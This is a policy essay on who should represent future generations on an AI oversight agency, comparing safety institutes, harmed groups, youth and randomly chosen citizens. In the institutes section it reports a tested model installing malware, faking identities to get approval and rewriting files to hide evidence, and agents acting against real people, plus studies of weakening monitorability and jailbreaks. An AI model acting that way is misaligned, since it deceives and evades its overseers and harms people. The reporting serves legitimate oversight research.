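Assigning the role also guards against feigned motives, because nobody can gain a place by pretending to care if the organisers decide who plays which part. People apply for the agency's seat, so the selectors still have to judge their motives, but the law could copy part of the method by requiring the holder to argue for future people's power to decide, even when she personally thinks the living have the better case.

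### Looking for motive before the appointment

What a candidate has already given up is better evidence of motive than what has happened to her. The tester may have published a result that embarrassed a company he might have worked for. The head of the charity may have opposed a measure that would have pleased his supporters, because it left later people with less control. Such acts can also be calculated, but they are hard to stage, particularly years before anyone thought of creating the seat. Selectors should take candidates' wealth into account, because a rich candidate can turn down a salary more easily than the translator can.

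The selectors can also use Ruttan and colleagues' findings in the interview. They could describe a family in 2080 that has stopped contesting the decisions of an automated welfare office and now lives on illegal work. A candidate who asks why the family stopped is more promising than one who says she would never have given up. The scenario works best if candidates do not know its purpose, so the selectors should change it every time.

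Selectors can rate motive as strong, partial, weak or none, as they did with knowledge and experience, but they should not let a high rating for experience raise the rating for motive. On the facts so far, the translator, Haddad and the tester all get "unknown" for motive, so the agency should rely more on controls after the appointment.

### What can stand in for accountability

Only living people can question or remove the representative. Setälä points out that their public debate can expose the most distorted claims about the future. But every substitute for accountability has gaps, so the agency needs several substitutes with different gaps.

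**A narrow written brief** gives everyone a standard to judge the representative by. Setälä notes that people have invoked future generations to support widely accepted aims, such as a liveable environment, but also disputed ones, such as preserving certain cultural values, and even the restoration of empires. If the brief were limited to keeping later people able to understand, change and stop AI systems, observers could tell when a representative used the seat to campaign about taxes or religion, but the brief wouldn't help them spot one who kept to the subject and did the work badly.

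Published reasons allow critics to find factual errors and contradictions. Suppose the tester demands strict evidence before he supports a longer wait for one company, but accepts a vague assurance from another. If he has to publish his reasons, a journalist can compare the two statements. But published reasons don't reveal his motives, since a clever person can find respectable arguments for whatever suits him. They also don't cover matters he never raised. The agency should therefore require him to put a short statement on record for every proposed extension of the waiting period, even when he has no objection.

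Outside auditors can look for negligence that doesn't show in a representative's published reasons. They could pick a few decisions at random each year and check whether he read the test results, asked for missing ones and consulted people who disagreed with him. To do this for AI, they need access to the same confidential company material he had, and they should not depend on him or the companies for their fees. Auditors are good at finding skipped work, but they can't tell whether people in 2090 would have liked his judgment. They may also share his blind spots, especially if they trained at the same few laboratories.

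**Disclosure of funding and career ties** makes it easier to spot the private agendas that Karnein warns about. The representative should declare shares, grants, past employers and close relatives in the industry, and any job talks as soon as they begin. Disclosure does not reveal ties that leave no record, such as an unspoken hope of being hired or loyalty to old friends. It also does not remove a conflict of interest, so the rules must specify when the representative has to withdraw from a decision.

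**Fixed terms** protect a representative from dismissal for doing the job properly. Byskov and Hyams note that many writers think representatives of future generations should not depend on current voters' favour, since even a highly motivated politician can lose office for neglecting those voters. Israel's commissioner had the power to delay policy. Israel abolished the office, officially because of doubts about the commissioner's legitimacy, but Setälä suggests the real reason may have been that some of the commissioner's views went against strong present interests. A fixed term that could be cut short only for proven misconduct would have protected the commissioner from dismissal, but it would not have prevented the abolition of the office.

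A single term of perhaps six years also removes the temptation to please whoever decides on reappointment. But towards the end, the tester may start to think about who will employ him next. Banning him from joining companies he has dealt with until two years or so after he leaves reduces that problem. If the ban is long and unpaid, though, only people with private money will be able to apply. Fixed terms also keep a lazy or captured representative in office, so the auditors need a way to start a misconduct hearing.

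### Warning signs

Two or three of the following signs together would justify a hearing. None of them proves a bad motive, and a conscientious person may show one in a difficult year.

- The representative's positions nearly always match the interests of a funder, a former employer or a likely future one.
- The representative has never taken a position that cost them money, allies or popularity.
- The representative raises long-term risks in speeches but not in meetings where the agency could act on them.
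- The representative stops asking for test results, or accepts late and incomplete ones without complaint.
- The examples in the representative's arguments are all living people with a present grievance.
- The representative blames future people in advance for not adapting, usually by comparison with their own success in doing so.
- Claims about what future people will want become more detailed over time, although no new evidence has appeared.
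- The representative resists audits, asks to widen the brief, or is slow to declare a new tie.

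## Government AI safety institutes as representatives

The safety tester who applied for the agency's seat works for a government institute, and Congress could give the seat to such an institute instead of to one of its staff. Unlike an individual, an institute does not look for a new job near the end of its term, and it can replace the person it sends to the board if that person turns out to be lazy.

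Government AI safety institutes' best qualification as representatives is their early access to models. The UK's AI Security Institute tests models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta before their wide release, according to Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours*. In one recent test, Anthropic's Mythos model tried to install malicious software, made up identities to persuade people to approve its actions, and rewrote files to hide the evidence. Nobody had specifically instructed it to do this, and the researchers stopped the test after about an hour. Campaigners usually can't discover such behaviour themselves until a model is released.

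Institute staff also work outside the companies. Private evaluation firms do similar work, and Amodei and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, have promoted them. But Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* points out that the companies can limit these firms' access or stop using them. A company may refuse to cooperate with a government institute but cannot dismiss it.

Pettit looks largely for expertise and distance from interested parties in an indicative representative, one whose decisions are evidence of how the people it represents would decide. Gonzalez-Ricoy and Rey think offices for future generations fit his model because they have a defined task and employ specialists with established reputations. Safety institutes are staffed similarly but do worse on his other conditions.

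### A clear remit to serve someone else

Pettit's first condition is a well-defined task. The UK's AI Security Institute exists to give governments scientific knowledge about the dangers of advanced AI, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. It has studied more than 30 leading systems, including what they can do in cybersecurity, chemistry and biology, but it does not approve or ban models.

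Its American counterpart is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. It began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the center as industry's main contact in the US government for testing and research on commercial systems. In 2026 the center agreed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before release. NIST adds that the center renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect directives from the Commerce Secretary.

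Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) report in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that ten other countries, including France and Japan, have set up similar bodies, often with British help. An international network lets the institutes compare methods. It started as a network of "AI Safety Institutes", and by February 2026 the AI Security Institute was calling it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

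These tasks are reasonably clear, but they do not include representing future generations. The British mission statement names governments as the beneficiaries, and the American one names industry. Neither mentions people not yet born or any duty to weigh their interests against those of the living. A clear remit makes a body's decisions a guide to what a group would decide only if the remit concerns that group. A hospital laboratory, for example, has a clear task, but its blood tests do not show whether a patient would choose surgery.

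Congress could fix this by requiring an institute to report on whether later people would still be able to understand, change and stop the AI systems they inherit. Testers already study similar questions. Gonzalez-Ricoy and Rey mention similarly narrow proposals, which would restrict offices for future generations to a few interests that nearly everyone will have, such as physiological needs and self-government.

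The new task would have to explicitly include slow dangers. The US center concentrates on "demonstrable risks", according to the Financial Express article *Who is Arvind Raman?*. Testing a single model can demonstrate that it helps with a cyberattack, but not that governments will stop listening to citizens over the next fifty years.

### Independence from ministers and companies

Pettit also wants indicative representatives to serve the community without elected politicians being able to dismiss them at will. The US center falls well short of this independence. In April 2026 the administration hired a director and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after about three months, and the Commerce Department gave no reason. Arvind Raman, who runs the office that oversees the center, became acting director.

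In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* cited a report that the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would answer to Michael Kratsios, head of its science and technology office, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the center's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

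The center has also stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular AI systems perform, and in August members of Congress started asking why. On November 24, however, it asked for public comments on draft guidance, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), where "uplift" means the extra ability people gain by using AI. Outsiders can therefore still read how the center thinks AI systems should be tested, but not how a given system performed.

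The center's move towards the White House is a handicap for representing future generations, because a representative sometimes has to oppose the president in public. Some people welcome the move because it could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. That is a fair argument if the center's job is to advise, since an adviser needs the decision-maker's attention.

The name changes point in the same direction. In a US Department of Commerce statement announcing the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation, and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. NIST's consortium of outside organisations, which had about 280 members, dropped "safety" from its name in May 2026. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and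 call for members* links the new name and scope to the administration's AI Action Plan.

The latest name follows an order from President Trump that federal agencies say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* notes that scientists use that term for AI that outperforms people at every mental task. A testing body that has to use the president's term for what it tests would find it hard to tell him that people in 2090 need a longer waiting period.

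The UK institute also replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name, but it still warns ministers about loss of control. On November 29, 2026, its directors wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, the letter describes present safety techniques as seriously limited, with no reliable evidence that they will be good enough for much more capable systems.

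10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* records that Burnham quoted the institute's conclusion to a parliamentary committee and asked for the letter to be published. The public therefore got candid advice within a day. But the institute is part of a government ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and a prime minister who disliked the next letter might not ask for it to be published.

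The institutes also depend on their governments for money. The US center gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, and governments can cut either budget without changing the mandate. The UK institute also funds other researchers. By February 2026 its Alignment Project, which supports research on making AI systems behave as intended, had £27 million from several partners and was funding 60 projects. This work is useful, but it means that some of the researchers best able to criticise the institute also receive grants from it.

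Companies also have leverage over the institutes. The UK institute has no legal power to make a company hand over a model, so it relies on goodwill, which Cavanaugh and Camilleri consider a weakness of its whole approach. A company could respond to an embarrassing report by delaying access to its next model. Even early access may come too late. In its summary of the letter to Burnham, Inc. Russia reports that companies increasingly use their strongest models internally for months before release, and may never release some of them. If the danger is a model that helps to build its successor, the institute would need access during that period of internal use.

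Constitutional protection would make an institute harder to interfere with. Gonzalez-Ricoy and Rey warn that it could also take away the legitimacy such a body has because elected politicians created it and can close it. They describe building public support as a softer form of protection. Hungary's commissioner for future generations took complaints from the public, and the Welsh commissioner tries to reach communities directly. People an office has helped may object when a minister attacks it. Safety institutes deal mostly with companies and officials, so few voters would notice if one lost its independence.

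Stix (2021), in *Foundations for the Future*, argues that institutions are difficult to change once they exist, so early decisions about their purpose, membership and capacity limit what governments can do later. The US center is at least a partial counterexample, because the administration changed its declared purpose less than two years after it was created. Anyone who wants an institute to keep protecting future people should put that purpose in a statute rather than rely on the institute being difficult to change.

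### Expertise without experience

The institutes do much better on expertise, which is also the knowledge part of the similarity test. The UK institute attracts top technical staff although it pays less than private companies. Its testers look for "universal jailbreaks", general methods of getting round a model's safety rules. The time they needed to find one rose from minutes to several hours between two generations of models, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. A representative needs measurements like this to judge whether safeguards are improving.

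*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), which the institute published on December 2, 2026, is more worrying. Companies commonly use one AI model to monitor another. The monitor reads what the other model does, and often the reasoning it writes down as it plans, so that it can block a harmful action in time. This works only if the watched model's actions or reasoning reveal the harm. While testing models before release, the team tracked the properties that make such monitoring possible. Many are weakening, some faster than the team had expected.

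In May the institute published *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which draws on 25 interviews with experts and sets out how oversight might deteriorate. The institute correctly predicted the decline, though some of it happened faster than it expected. Few candidates could show selectors an earlier prediction as relevant as this.

In August 2026 the AI Security Institute disclosed that AI agents had taken sustained action against real people during one of its cybersecurity tests, for which it had given the agents internet access. The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened internet access, introduced live monitoring and redesigned the tests. By October it could resume most of them (AI Security Institute, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). The accident shows that even specialists can underestimate the systems they study.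 It does not change the institute's rating much, because a body that investigates its mistake and publishes the result is likely to know more afterwards.

For a sudden loss of control, the UK institute deserves a "strong" rating for knowledge. The US center may know as much, but selectors can't check because its evaluation reports are unpublished. For a slow loss of influence, "partial" is a fairer rating for both. The UK institute does some work on society, such as a five-language benchmark that measures whether AI systems admit to being AI when people ask. That work is useful, but it offers little evidence of how a state would treat citizens whose taxes it no longer needed.

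An institute scores "none" on the experience part of the test because it cannot live through anything itself, and its staff belong to a profession whose influence has grown with AI. An individual tester may have grown up under a dictatorship, but nobody hires testers for that reason. The AI version of the criterion lets a representative make up for missing experience by consulting people who have it. The 25 interviews for the May report were with experts, a sensible choice for a study of technical oversight. A representative would also have to interview people like Haddad, who spent forty years in a state that did not need his taxes, but the institutes' mission statements do not require this.

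### Whose motive counts

Pettit's remaining condition is motivation. Gonzalez-Ricoy and Rey explain that it can come from inside, when representatives share interests with the represented, or from outside, for instance when misconduct would ruin their reputation. Institute staff may have both kinds. Accepting a lower salary to test dangerous models is some evidence of motive, but it is weaker than it looks because a few years at an institute may lead to a very well-paid job at a company.

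If a government AI safety institute represents future generations, the motives of its individual testers matter less, because ministers decide what it works on and what happens to its findings. In the US, the administration's first priority is the race with other countries. Scott Kupor, vice chair of the White House task force on AI, said its goal was to ensure that "we continue to win" and do so responsibly, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. He also argued against a broad slowdown because rivals would not slow down. Trump went further in September, writing that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

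Burnham, by contrast, wants an international agreement that people must always keep control of AI. That principle would protect future people as well as present ones. But he also believes that elected governments serving the public should shape AI's future, and future generations can't vote for those governments. He could lose office over jobs or hospitals long before anyone knew whether his AI policy had worked.

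National interests and those of future generations often overlap, since no government wants to lose control of its computers. They differ on how long the waiting period should be. A minister may reasonably fear that a hostile state will take the lead within five years, and prefer 60 days to a year. Someone born in 2090 may care a great deal whether anyone checked the model properly, but very little which country led in 2031, unless that country used its lead to entrench its power.

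The international network does not remove this bias. Stix observes that a coordinating institution tends to amplify the interests its members share and may neglect countries and groups that do not belong. Future generations are not members of any such institution. Twelve governments could agree on an excellent method for measuring a risk and still agree to impose that risk on people born later.

The testers might privately favor future people when judging how long the agency should wait, but the institute's official answer has to stay within its mandate. In Setälä's terms, the institute may describe a danger accurately and still be negligent, because nobody has given it the job of weighing that danger on later people's behalf. On the present evidence, it is reasonable to rate the UK institute's motive "partial", given its public warnings and its openness about the August accident, and the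 US center's "weak".

### Who has the authority to weigh generations

If the agency had the December report and had to choose between waiting 60 days and waiting a year, the institute could explain which kinds of monitoring have become less reliable, and perhaps whether anyone could repair them in 60 days. It could not work out from its measurements whether a patient with a fatal disease should wait ten months longer for a new drug so that people in 2090 face a smaller risk. The conclusion that Burnham quoted mentions "potentially significant consequences for harm" but not who would suffer it. A representative has to recommend something, whereas the British government described the institute's trends report as "not intended to make policy recommendations", a restraint that suits a scientific body.

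Weighing one generation against another is a value judgement, and technical staff have no special authority to make it. Gonzalez-Ricoy and Rey report that the office of Israel's commissioner for future generations struggled to decide whether future generations included children already born, what their interests were, and which policies to prioritize when each would benefit different people. Training in environmental law or computer science does not settle such questions. Experts also tend to come from similar social backgrounds, so they may overlook values that many future people will hold.

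A defender of the institutes could reply that a representative with a narrow brief has few value judgments to make. If the representative only has to ask whether people in 2080 could still switch a system off, the question is largely factual, and testers are the best people to answer it. This is partly right, but no test will show that the chance of losing control is zero, so somebody must decide whether a chance of, for example, one in a thousand is low enough.

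According to Inc. Russia's summary of the letter, developers currently decide that for themselves, and outsiders often cannot check whether they keep to their own limits. The UK institute plans to publish draft voluntary standards on monitoring, risk management and the transparency of automated research. These standards are badly needed, but a useful standard for managing risk depends on a judgement about how much risk is acceptable. The institute's staff could end up making that value judgement as if it were a technical one.

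One remedy is to put experts and elected officials on the same board, so that someone voters can remove is accountable for the value judgement. But those voters all belong to the present generation, so the board would bring back the pressure that Pettit's condition of independence is meant to keep out. Members from outside politics, such as a retired judge or a historian, would avoid most of that pressure, but they would have no better claim to know what people in 2090 value.

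Public engagement is the other remedy Gonzalez-Ricoy and Rey mention. It could show an institute how people without technical training think about the risks and which losses the experts have missed. Participants would mostly speak for themselves unless the organisers asked them to argue for future generations, as the Future Design experiments did.

A board or a group of citizens could supply the judgement that technical staff lack. But if either one decides how much weight future people should get, that body represents them, and the institute advises it.

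### An adviser with duties of its own

An institute should therefore advise the representative of future generations rather than serve as one. Britain already has a similar arrangement, except that its institute briefs the prime minister on the risks, and he chairs a new cabinet committee on the benefits and dangers of AI. Nobody there has the specific job of speaking for people not yet born.

A representative of future generations would need a right to the same service. The law should let the representative ask for a particular test and require an answer by a fixed date. Ministers should not be able to edit the answer, and the institute should publish it, leaving out only details that would help an attacker. Staff who disagree with the official finding should be able to attach their own. The institute would also need a legal right to access models that companies use internally, since a company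 may stop cooperating voluntarily when it has something to hide.

The representative should be free to consult more than one institute. An American representative who could not get a candid answer from the US center might ask Britain's AI Security Institute, whose expertise Burnham has offered to other countries. The institute already shares research findings with its Australian counterpart and has agreed to work with Germany. A foreign institute has its own national interest, but if both it and the domestic institute find that a model is hard to monitor, political pressure in one country is less likely to explain the finding.

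In an emergency, a company might want permission within days to use a powerful new model while no representative is in office. An institute would be a poor substitute for a proper representative, but better than none, and could fill the role for that one decision under a written instruction to protect future people's ability to stop or change what the model helps to build.

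## People affected by AI, young people and randomly chosen citizens

A safety institute is rated "none" for experience because only people can have lived experience. Congress could give the institute's seat to an ordinary person instead. It could choose someone AI has already harmed, or a young person, since the young will live longest with today's decisions. It could also choose someone by lottery from the whole population.

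### People whom AI has already harmed

Byskov and Hyams favour communities already suffering from climate change to represent future generations, because these communities have lived through a milder form of what is coming. The closest equivalent group for AI is probably families whom automated welfare systems have wrongly accused of fraud.

In the best-known case, the Dutch tax authority spent more than a decade wrongly accusing roughly 26,000 parents of cheating on childcare benefits. For several of those years, officials used a risk-scoring program to help choose which claims to check, and foreign nationality was one of its risk factors. Officials often demanded the entire benefit back over a missing signature or a small unpaid fee, so some families owed tens of thousands of euros. Many parents who asked what they had done wrong got no useful answer, and for years the courts upheld the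 demands. Lawyers, journalists and a few members of parliament eventually exposed the affair, and the government resigned over it in January 2021.

These parents have experienced a small version of a slow and lasting loss of human influence. They know which safeguards failed them and which finally worked, which would help a representative who has to maintain such safeguards. But they regained some of their influence, whereas people in 2080 would not, so "partial" is a fair rating for their experience. Some of their children may deserve a slightly higher rating, because they grew up with the debts and cannot remember life before them.

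Knowledge varies more from parent to parent. The program only helped pick claims to check, and much of the harshness came from the law and the officials who applied it, so a parent who blames the software for everything would misjudge how a state comes to ignore its citizens. One who spent years reading the files may understand that better than most engineers. The best evidence of good motives would be that a parent kept campaigning for other families after winning her own case. Ruttan and colleagues' findings are a reason to check whether she looks down on parents who gave up.

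Workers displaced by AI, such as the translator, are the other obvious group. Her experience rates only "weak" for the slow scenario, but some workers have experienced one part of that scenario, the loss of bargaining power. In 2023, Hollywood screenwriters went on strike for nearly five months and won limits on the studios' use of AI, because the studios still needed them. A translator whose clients are happy with machine output cannot put pressure on them by stopping work. In the slow scenario, whole populations lose this kind of leverage over their governments. A union organiser who has seen the threat of a strike lose its force could therefore rate "partial", although she can still vote and her government still needs her taxes.

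Neither group has experienced anything like a sudden loss of control, so both get a rating of "none" for that scenario. Dutch officials could have switched off the risk-scoring program at any time, and the translator's clients could go back to hiring people.

### Quick relief or lasting protection

People in trouble may want help now, even if it harms people later. Byskov and Hyams consider this objection for the climate, where a flooded community might support sea walls paid for with debt that later generations would have to repay. They reply first that present and future victims often need the same policies. Inequality makes people more vulnerable to climate change, for example, so reducing it helps the poor today and, if the change lasts, their descendants too. They also reply that people who have suffered will feel for future victims and want to spare them. The evidence on whether hardship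 makes people more empathetic is mixed, so the answer to the objection has to rest mainly on the first reply.

Some AI policies would serve both people affected by AI today and future generations. One is a right to have a human official reverse an automated decision about benefits or taxes. To honour that right, a state must train officials who understand the cases, give them real authority, and keep a working way to override the system. Wrongly accused families need this today, and the same staff and controls would allow people in 2080 to change how their government treats them. The right would do little for either group if officials merely approved the system's decisions, and people who have dealt with such officials are well placed to insist on real review.

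The reply fails for the length of the waiting period. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligent AI to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left to live without it. With it, medicine could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, which would extend life expectancy to about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that launching the AI kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy whenever

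(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below about 97 percent.

That figure depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If AI added only 20 years to each life, the highest acceptable risk would fall to about 33 percent. The calculated limit also varies with how many years a person has left. For the same 20-year gain, it is 80 percent for someone with 5 years left and 25 percent for someone with 60 years left.

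Bostrom's fuller models include the option of waiting while safety research reduces the risk. In many of them, the best course is to reach the capability quickly and then pause for months or a few years before using it widely. He also argues that, other things being equal, people who are old, sick, poor or miserable should prefer an earlier launch than people who are comfortable. By this reasoning, a family ruined by false debts has more reason to want an early launch than the official responsible for those debts.

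Bostrom counts only the interests of people who already exist and leaves future generations for later work. His models are therefore useful here mainly for showing how far the interests of present and future people can diverge. If waiting one more year lowered the chance of a permanent loss of control by one percentage point, people born in 2090 would get the full benefit and lose almost nothing from the delay, while some people alive today would die during that year.

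Real people may not reason this way. Bostrom himself notes that few would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or ended it, and parents whom an automated system has accused of fraud may be warier of AI than anyone. Selectors should ask candidates about the waiting period instead of guessing their views from their circumstances. But selectors have more reason to expect people harmed by AI to side with future generations on how to keep control of existing systems than on how fast AI should advance.

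### Harm that differs from country to country

Climate damage is worst in countries that did little to cause it. Byskov and Hyams consider the objection that their proposal would force a lightly affected country to let foreigners speak for its future generations, which few voters would support. They reply that representation should happen at two levels. Each country would choose representatives from its own worst-hit citizens, favouring those least able to protect themselves. Most countries have such citizens; Germany, Belgium and the Netherlands, for example, had deadly floods in 2021. An international body would draw on vulnerable communities across the affected countries and could give extra weight to those hit hardest.

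The part of this answer that concerns nationality works for AI. Michigan's automated unemployment system wrongly accused tens of thousands of people of fraud between 2013 and 2015, so an American agency could appoint one of them instead of a Dutch mother. A claimant who could not afford a good lawyer would be a more suitable choice than one who could.

The international half needs a different justification. A farmer whose land is flooding today lives roughly where scientists expect some of the worst floods later. But we can infer little from false fraud accusations in one country about where people would suffer most if AI systems escaped control, since the systems could spread everywhere. Power over AI, however, differs greatly between countries. People in Kenya or Bolivia cannot vote for the Congress that sets the waiting period, and their own governments have little power over the AI companies.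 They already live with other people's decisions about AI, as future generations will. An international body should therefore reserve places for people from countries without leading AI companies because those people lack influence, whether or not AI has harmed them more than others.

### Youth quotas and extra votes for the young

Young people are not future generations as defined here, but they might make good proxies. Gonzalez-Ricoy and Rey identify two assumptions behind this idea. One is that young people's interests are closer than older people's to those of people not yet born, because their lives will overlap more with those people's lives and they will feel more of a policy's long-term effects. The other is that young people care more about the future. Morocco reserves 30 parliamentary seats for people under 40, though a country can have good reasons for a youth quota other than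 representing future generations.

*Better Procedures for Fairer Outcomes*, by the philosopher Juliana Bidadanure, is about justice between generations who are alive at the same time. She argues that young members of parliament would raise matters that older ones miss and would challenge prejudices about the young. France, for example, long denied its minimum income to people under 25, partly because politicians thought it would make them lazy. Bidadanure also thinks that a youth quota in parliament would signal to everyone, including young adults themselves, that young adults are fit to govern.

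On a University of Oxford politics blog, she suggests reserving 50 or more seats in the British parliament for people aged 18 to 30. Only 15 of the 650 members elected in 2010 were under 30. Here she does mention the long term, arguing that the young have a larger stake in policy because they will bear more of the consequences if it is short-sighted. But she acknowledges that young members would still have to please an ageing electorate, and that leaving out the young is less unfair than leaving out women, since everyone is young at some point.

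Kim Angell (2024), in *Should We Increase Young People's Voting Power?*, would instead change the electorate by making each person's voting power fall gradually with age. He gives the example of friends choosing a film. If romantic comedies give one of them nightmares for days, it seems fair that her vote should count for more. Angell concludes that people should have a say in proportion to how strongly a decision affects them, which is a weighted version of the all-affected principle. A parliament decides on almost everything, and its decisions shape what later parliaments can do, so the voters who will live longest with those decisions usually have the most at stake.

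Lock-in strengthens Angell's argument, because a decision that nobody can reverse affects a 20-year-old for perhaps sixty years and an 80-year-old for less than ten. It also shows why extra votes for the young would not represent the unborn. The 20-year-old could use her extra votes entirely for herself, while someone born in 2090 would have no vote despite living their whole life under the decision, unlike any living voter.

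Karnein and the philosopher Dominic Roser object to empowering the young as a way of protecting the environment. They think it undemocratic to give part of the electorate more influence because one likes its views. They also warn against exaggerating how much more the young have at stake than the old, when the unborn, foreigners and animals have a great deal at stake and no vote. According to Gonzalez-Ricoy and Rey, Karnein and Roser also argue that young people may prefer measures that bring benefits within their own lifetimes, such as adapting to climate change, over emissions cuts that help distant generations. People with little future of their own might even judge more impartially.

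Their doubt about the overlap in interests matters most for the agency's seat. A 20-year-old has far more at stake than a 70-year-old in a decision about 2050. But almost certainly neither will be alive in 2150, so age gives neither a personal interest in that year. The objection about favouring certain views is less serious here, because a seat for future generations is meant to represent one set of interests and the living have other seats. Ivo Wallimann-Helmer takes a middle position in *Can Youth Quotas help avoid Future Disasters?*, arguing that youth quotas cannot ensure long-term policy but can make today's decisions more legitimate in view of their long-term effects.

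### Are the young more patient?

Researchers can test the second assumption, that young people care more about the future. Psychologists and economists usually measure patience by offering people a choice between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later. In *Empowering Future People by Empowering the Young?*, the philosopher Tyler John reviewed these studies. Five found that people become less patient with age, six found the opposite, and three found no relationship. Many of the studies used delays of under a year, too short for life expectancy to matter much, but the three with delays of ten years or more also disagreed with one another.

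A larger analysis had a similar result. In 2022 the psychologist Kendra Seaman and her colleagues pooled 37 studies with more than 100,000 participants and found no sizeable relationship between adults' age and their patience.

People's patience with their own money may be a poor guide to their political views, so John also looks at voting. In a 1990 Swiss referendum that Bidadanure cites, 64 percent of voters under 30 wanted to phase out nuclear energy, compared with 47 percent of all voters. A study of 305 Swiss referendums found that a 20-year-old was 10 percent more likely than an 80-year-old to vote for environmental protection. Most of the other age differences it found concerned matters such as school spending and pensions, where people want different things because they are at different stages of life.

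Another study asked 1,213 Americans about reforms to Social Security, the public pension system, that would impose costs now to avoid larger ones later. Age made no discernible difference to their answers. Those who opposed the reforms did so mainly because they doubted that the policy would work or that later politicians would keep the promise. These doubts apply to AI rules too, since a voter of any age may see little point in a year's delay if she expects the next administration to cancel it.

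The evidence is too weak to justify giving someone the seat because they are young. At most, the Swiss result suggests a small advantage in environmental policy, which may not carry over to AI.

### What short AI timelines change

Much of the debate about youth quotas concerns climate change, where the worst effects may be decades away and many older people may not live to see them. The important decisions about AI may come within a few years. If a mistake in 2028 led to a loss of control in 2031, most people who are 70 today would live to see it, though young people would still have more years to lose.

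If AI timelines are short, children are also closer to the position of people not yet born. A child who is ten in December 2026 cannot vote until 2034, by which time decisions about AI may be irreversible. Unlike someone born in 2090, she can still say what she thinks, and her parents can vote with her in mind. This is a good argument for hearing children and teenagers in their own right, but it does not show that they would represent anyone else well.

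The best argument for young representatives is that their self-interest in how long to delay AI is closer to that of people in 2090 than their grandparents' is. Bostrom points out that the young and healthy can wait longer without much risk of dying before the benefits arrive. But their interests may not be close enough to those of people in 2090, because a healthy 25-year-old who hopes to live for centuries might support a two-year pause but not the twenty years that people in 2090 might prefer. People's opinions also don't always follow from their ages. In *Full speed ahead*, Olle Häggström mentions that he is 58 and calls Bostrom's case for speed abhorrent.

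John proposes a way to give young people a reason to care about the distant future, which their age alone does not provide. A youth assembly, chosen by lot from voters under about 40, would advise the government on long-term policy. Thirty years later, a new assembly would judge how well that advice had turned out and set the earlier members' pension bonuses accordingly. The new assembly would have a reason to be fair and far-sighted, because another assembly would judge it thirty years after that. In theory, these successive judgments extend each assembly's concern well beyond its members' lifetimes.

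AI could break this chain. If people lost control, no later assembly would be free to judge anyone. After a successful lock-in, the judges might generously reward the people who brought it about, just as Hall's former pupils would approve of her. Members who expect AI to make everyone rich or kill everyone within thirty years may not care about a pension bonus. John's scheme suits the slow scenario better, because effects over thirty years could be visible while people could still respond.

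### Citizens chosen by lot

A citizens' assembly is a group of randomly chosen people who hear experts, discuss a question and make recommendations. John's main example is Ireland's 100-member assembly, set up in 2016, which led to the referendum that removed the constitutional ban on abortion. The method has some appeal for governing AI because trust in the usual decision-makers is low. *Toward Representative AI Governance* (Rose, 2026) reports that nearly eight in ten Americans consider AI regulation urgent, and that their confidence in the federal government and in technology executives has collapsed.

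Several organizations have already consulted the public on AI. In October 2023, Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab held a deliberative poll on how chatbots should behave, surveying about 1,500 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States before and after they discussed the subject in small groups. Most thought a chatbot could use earlier conversations to improve its answers as long as users knew about it.

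The most recent example is the European Citizens' Panel on Democratic Resilience, which ended in November 2026. According to The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy*, about 150 randomly selected people from all 27 member states met for three sessions over three months and gave the European Commission 23 recommendations. AI was one of several topics, including media literacy and crisis preparedness. The panel called for more solidarity across generations, but the article mentions no member whose task was to speak for people not yet born. The questions in the Meta poll were also about living users.

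The Citizens' Track on AI is a campaign to put community assemblies and global citizen deliberation at the centre of international AI governance. Kevin Frazier's *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (2026) proposes a US council of 100 randomly chosen citizens, who would serve for two years after three months of training. They would select three "constitutions", documents that set out the values an AI model should follow, and companies would have to adopt one of them to win federal contracts. Each new council could amend or replace its predecessor's choices. That would suit future generations well because it would leave the decision open, but the council members would still be choosing for themselves and their contemporaries.

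A randomly chosen panel does not automatically score highly on the similarity test. Its members start with little knowledge of AI, though months of training would help, and few of them will have lived through anything like the long-run harms. A panel of 150 Dutch adults would have only about a one-in-four chance of including any of the wrongly accused parents. The organisers would need to invite people with such experience as witnesses, which would satisfy the duty to consult.

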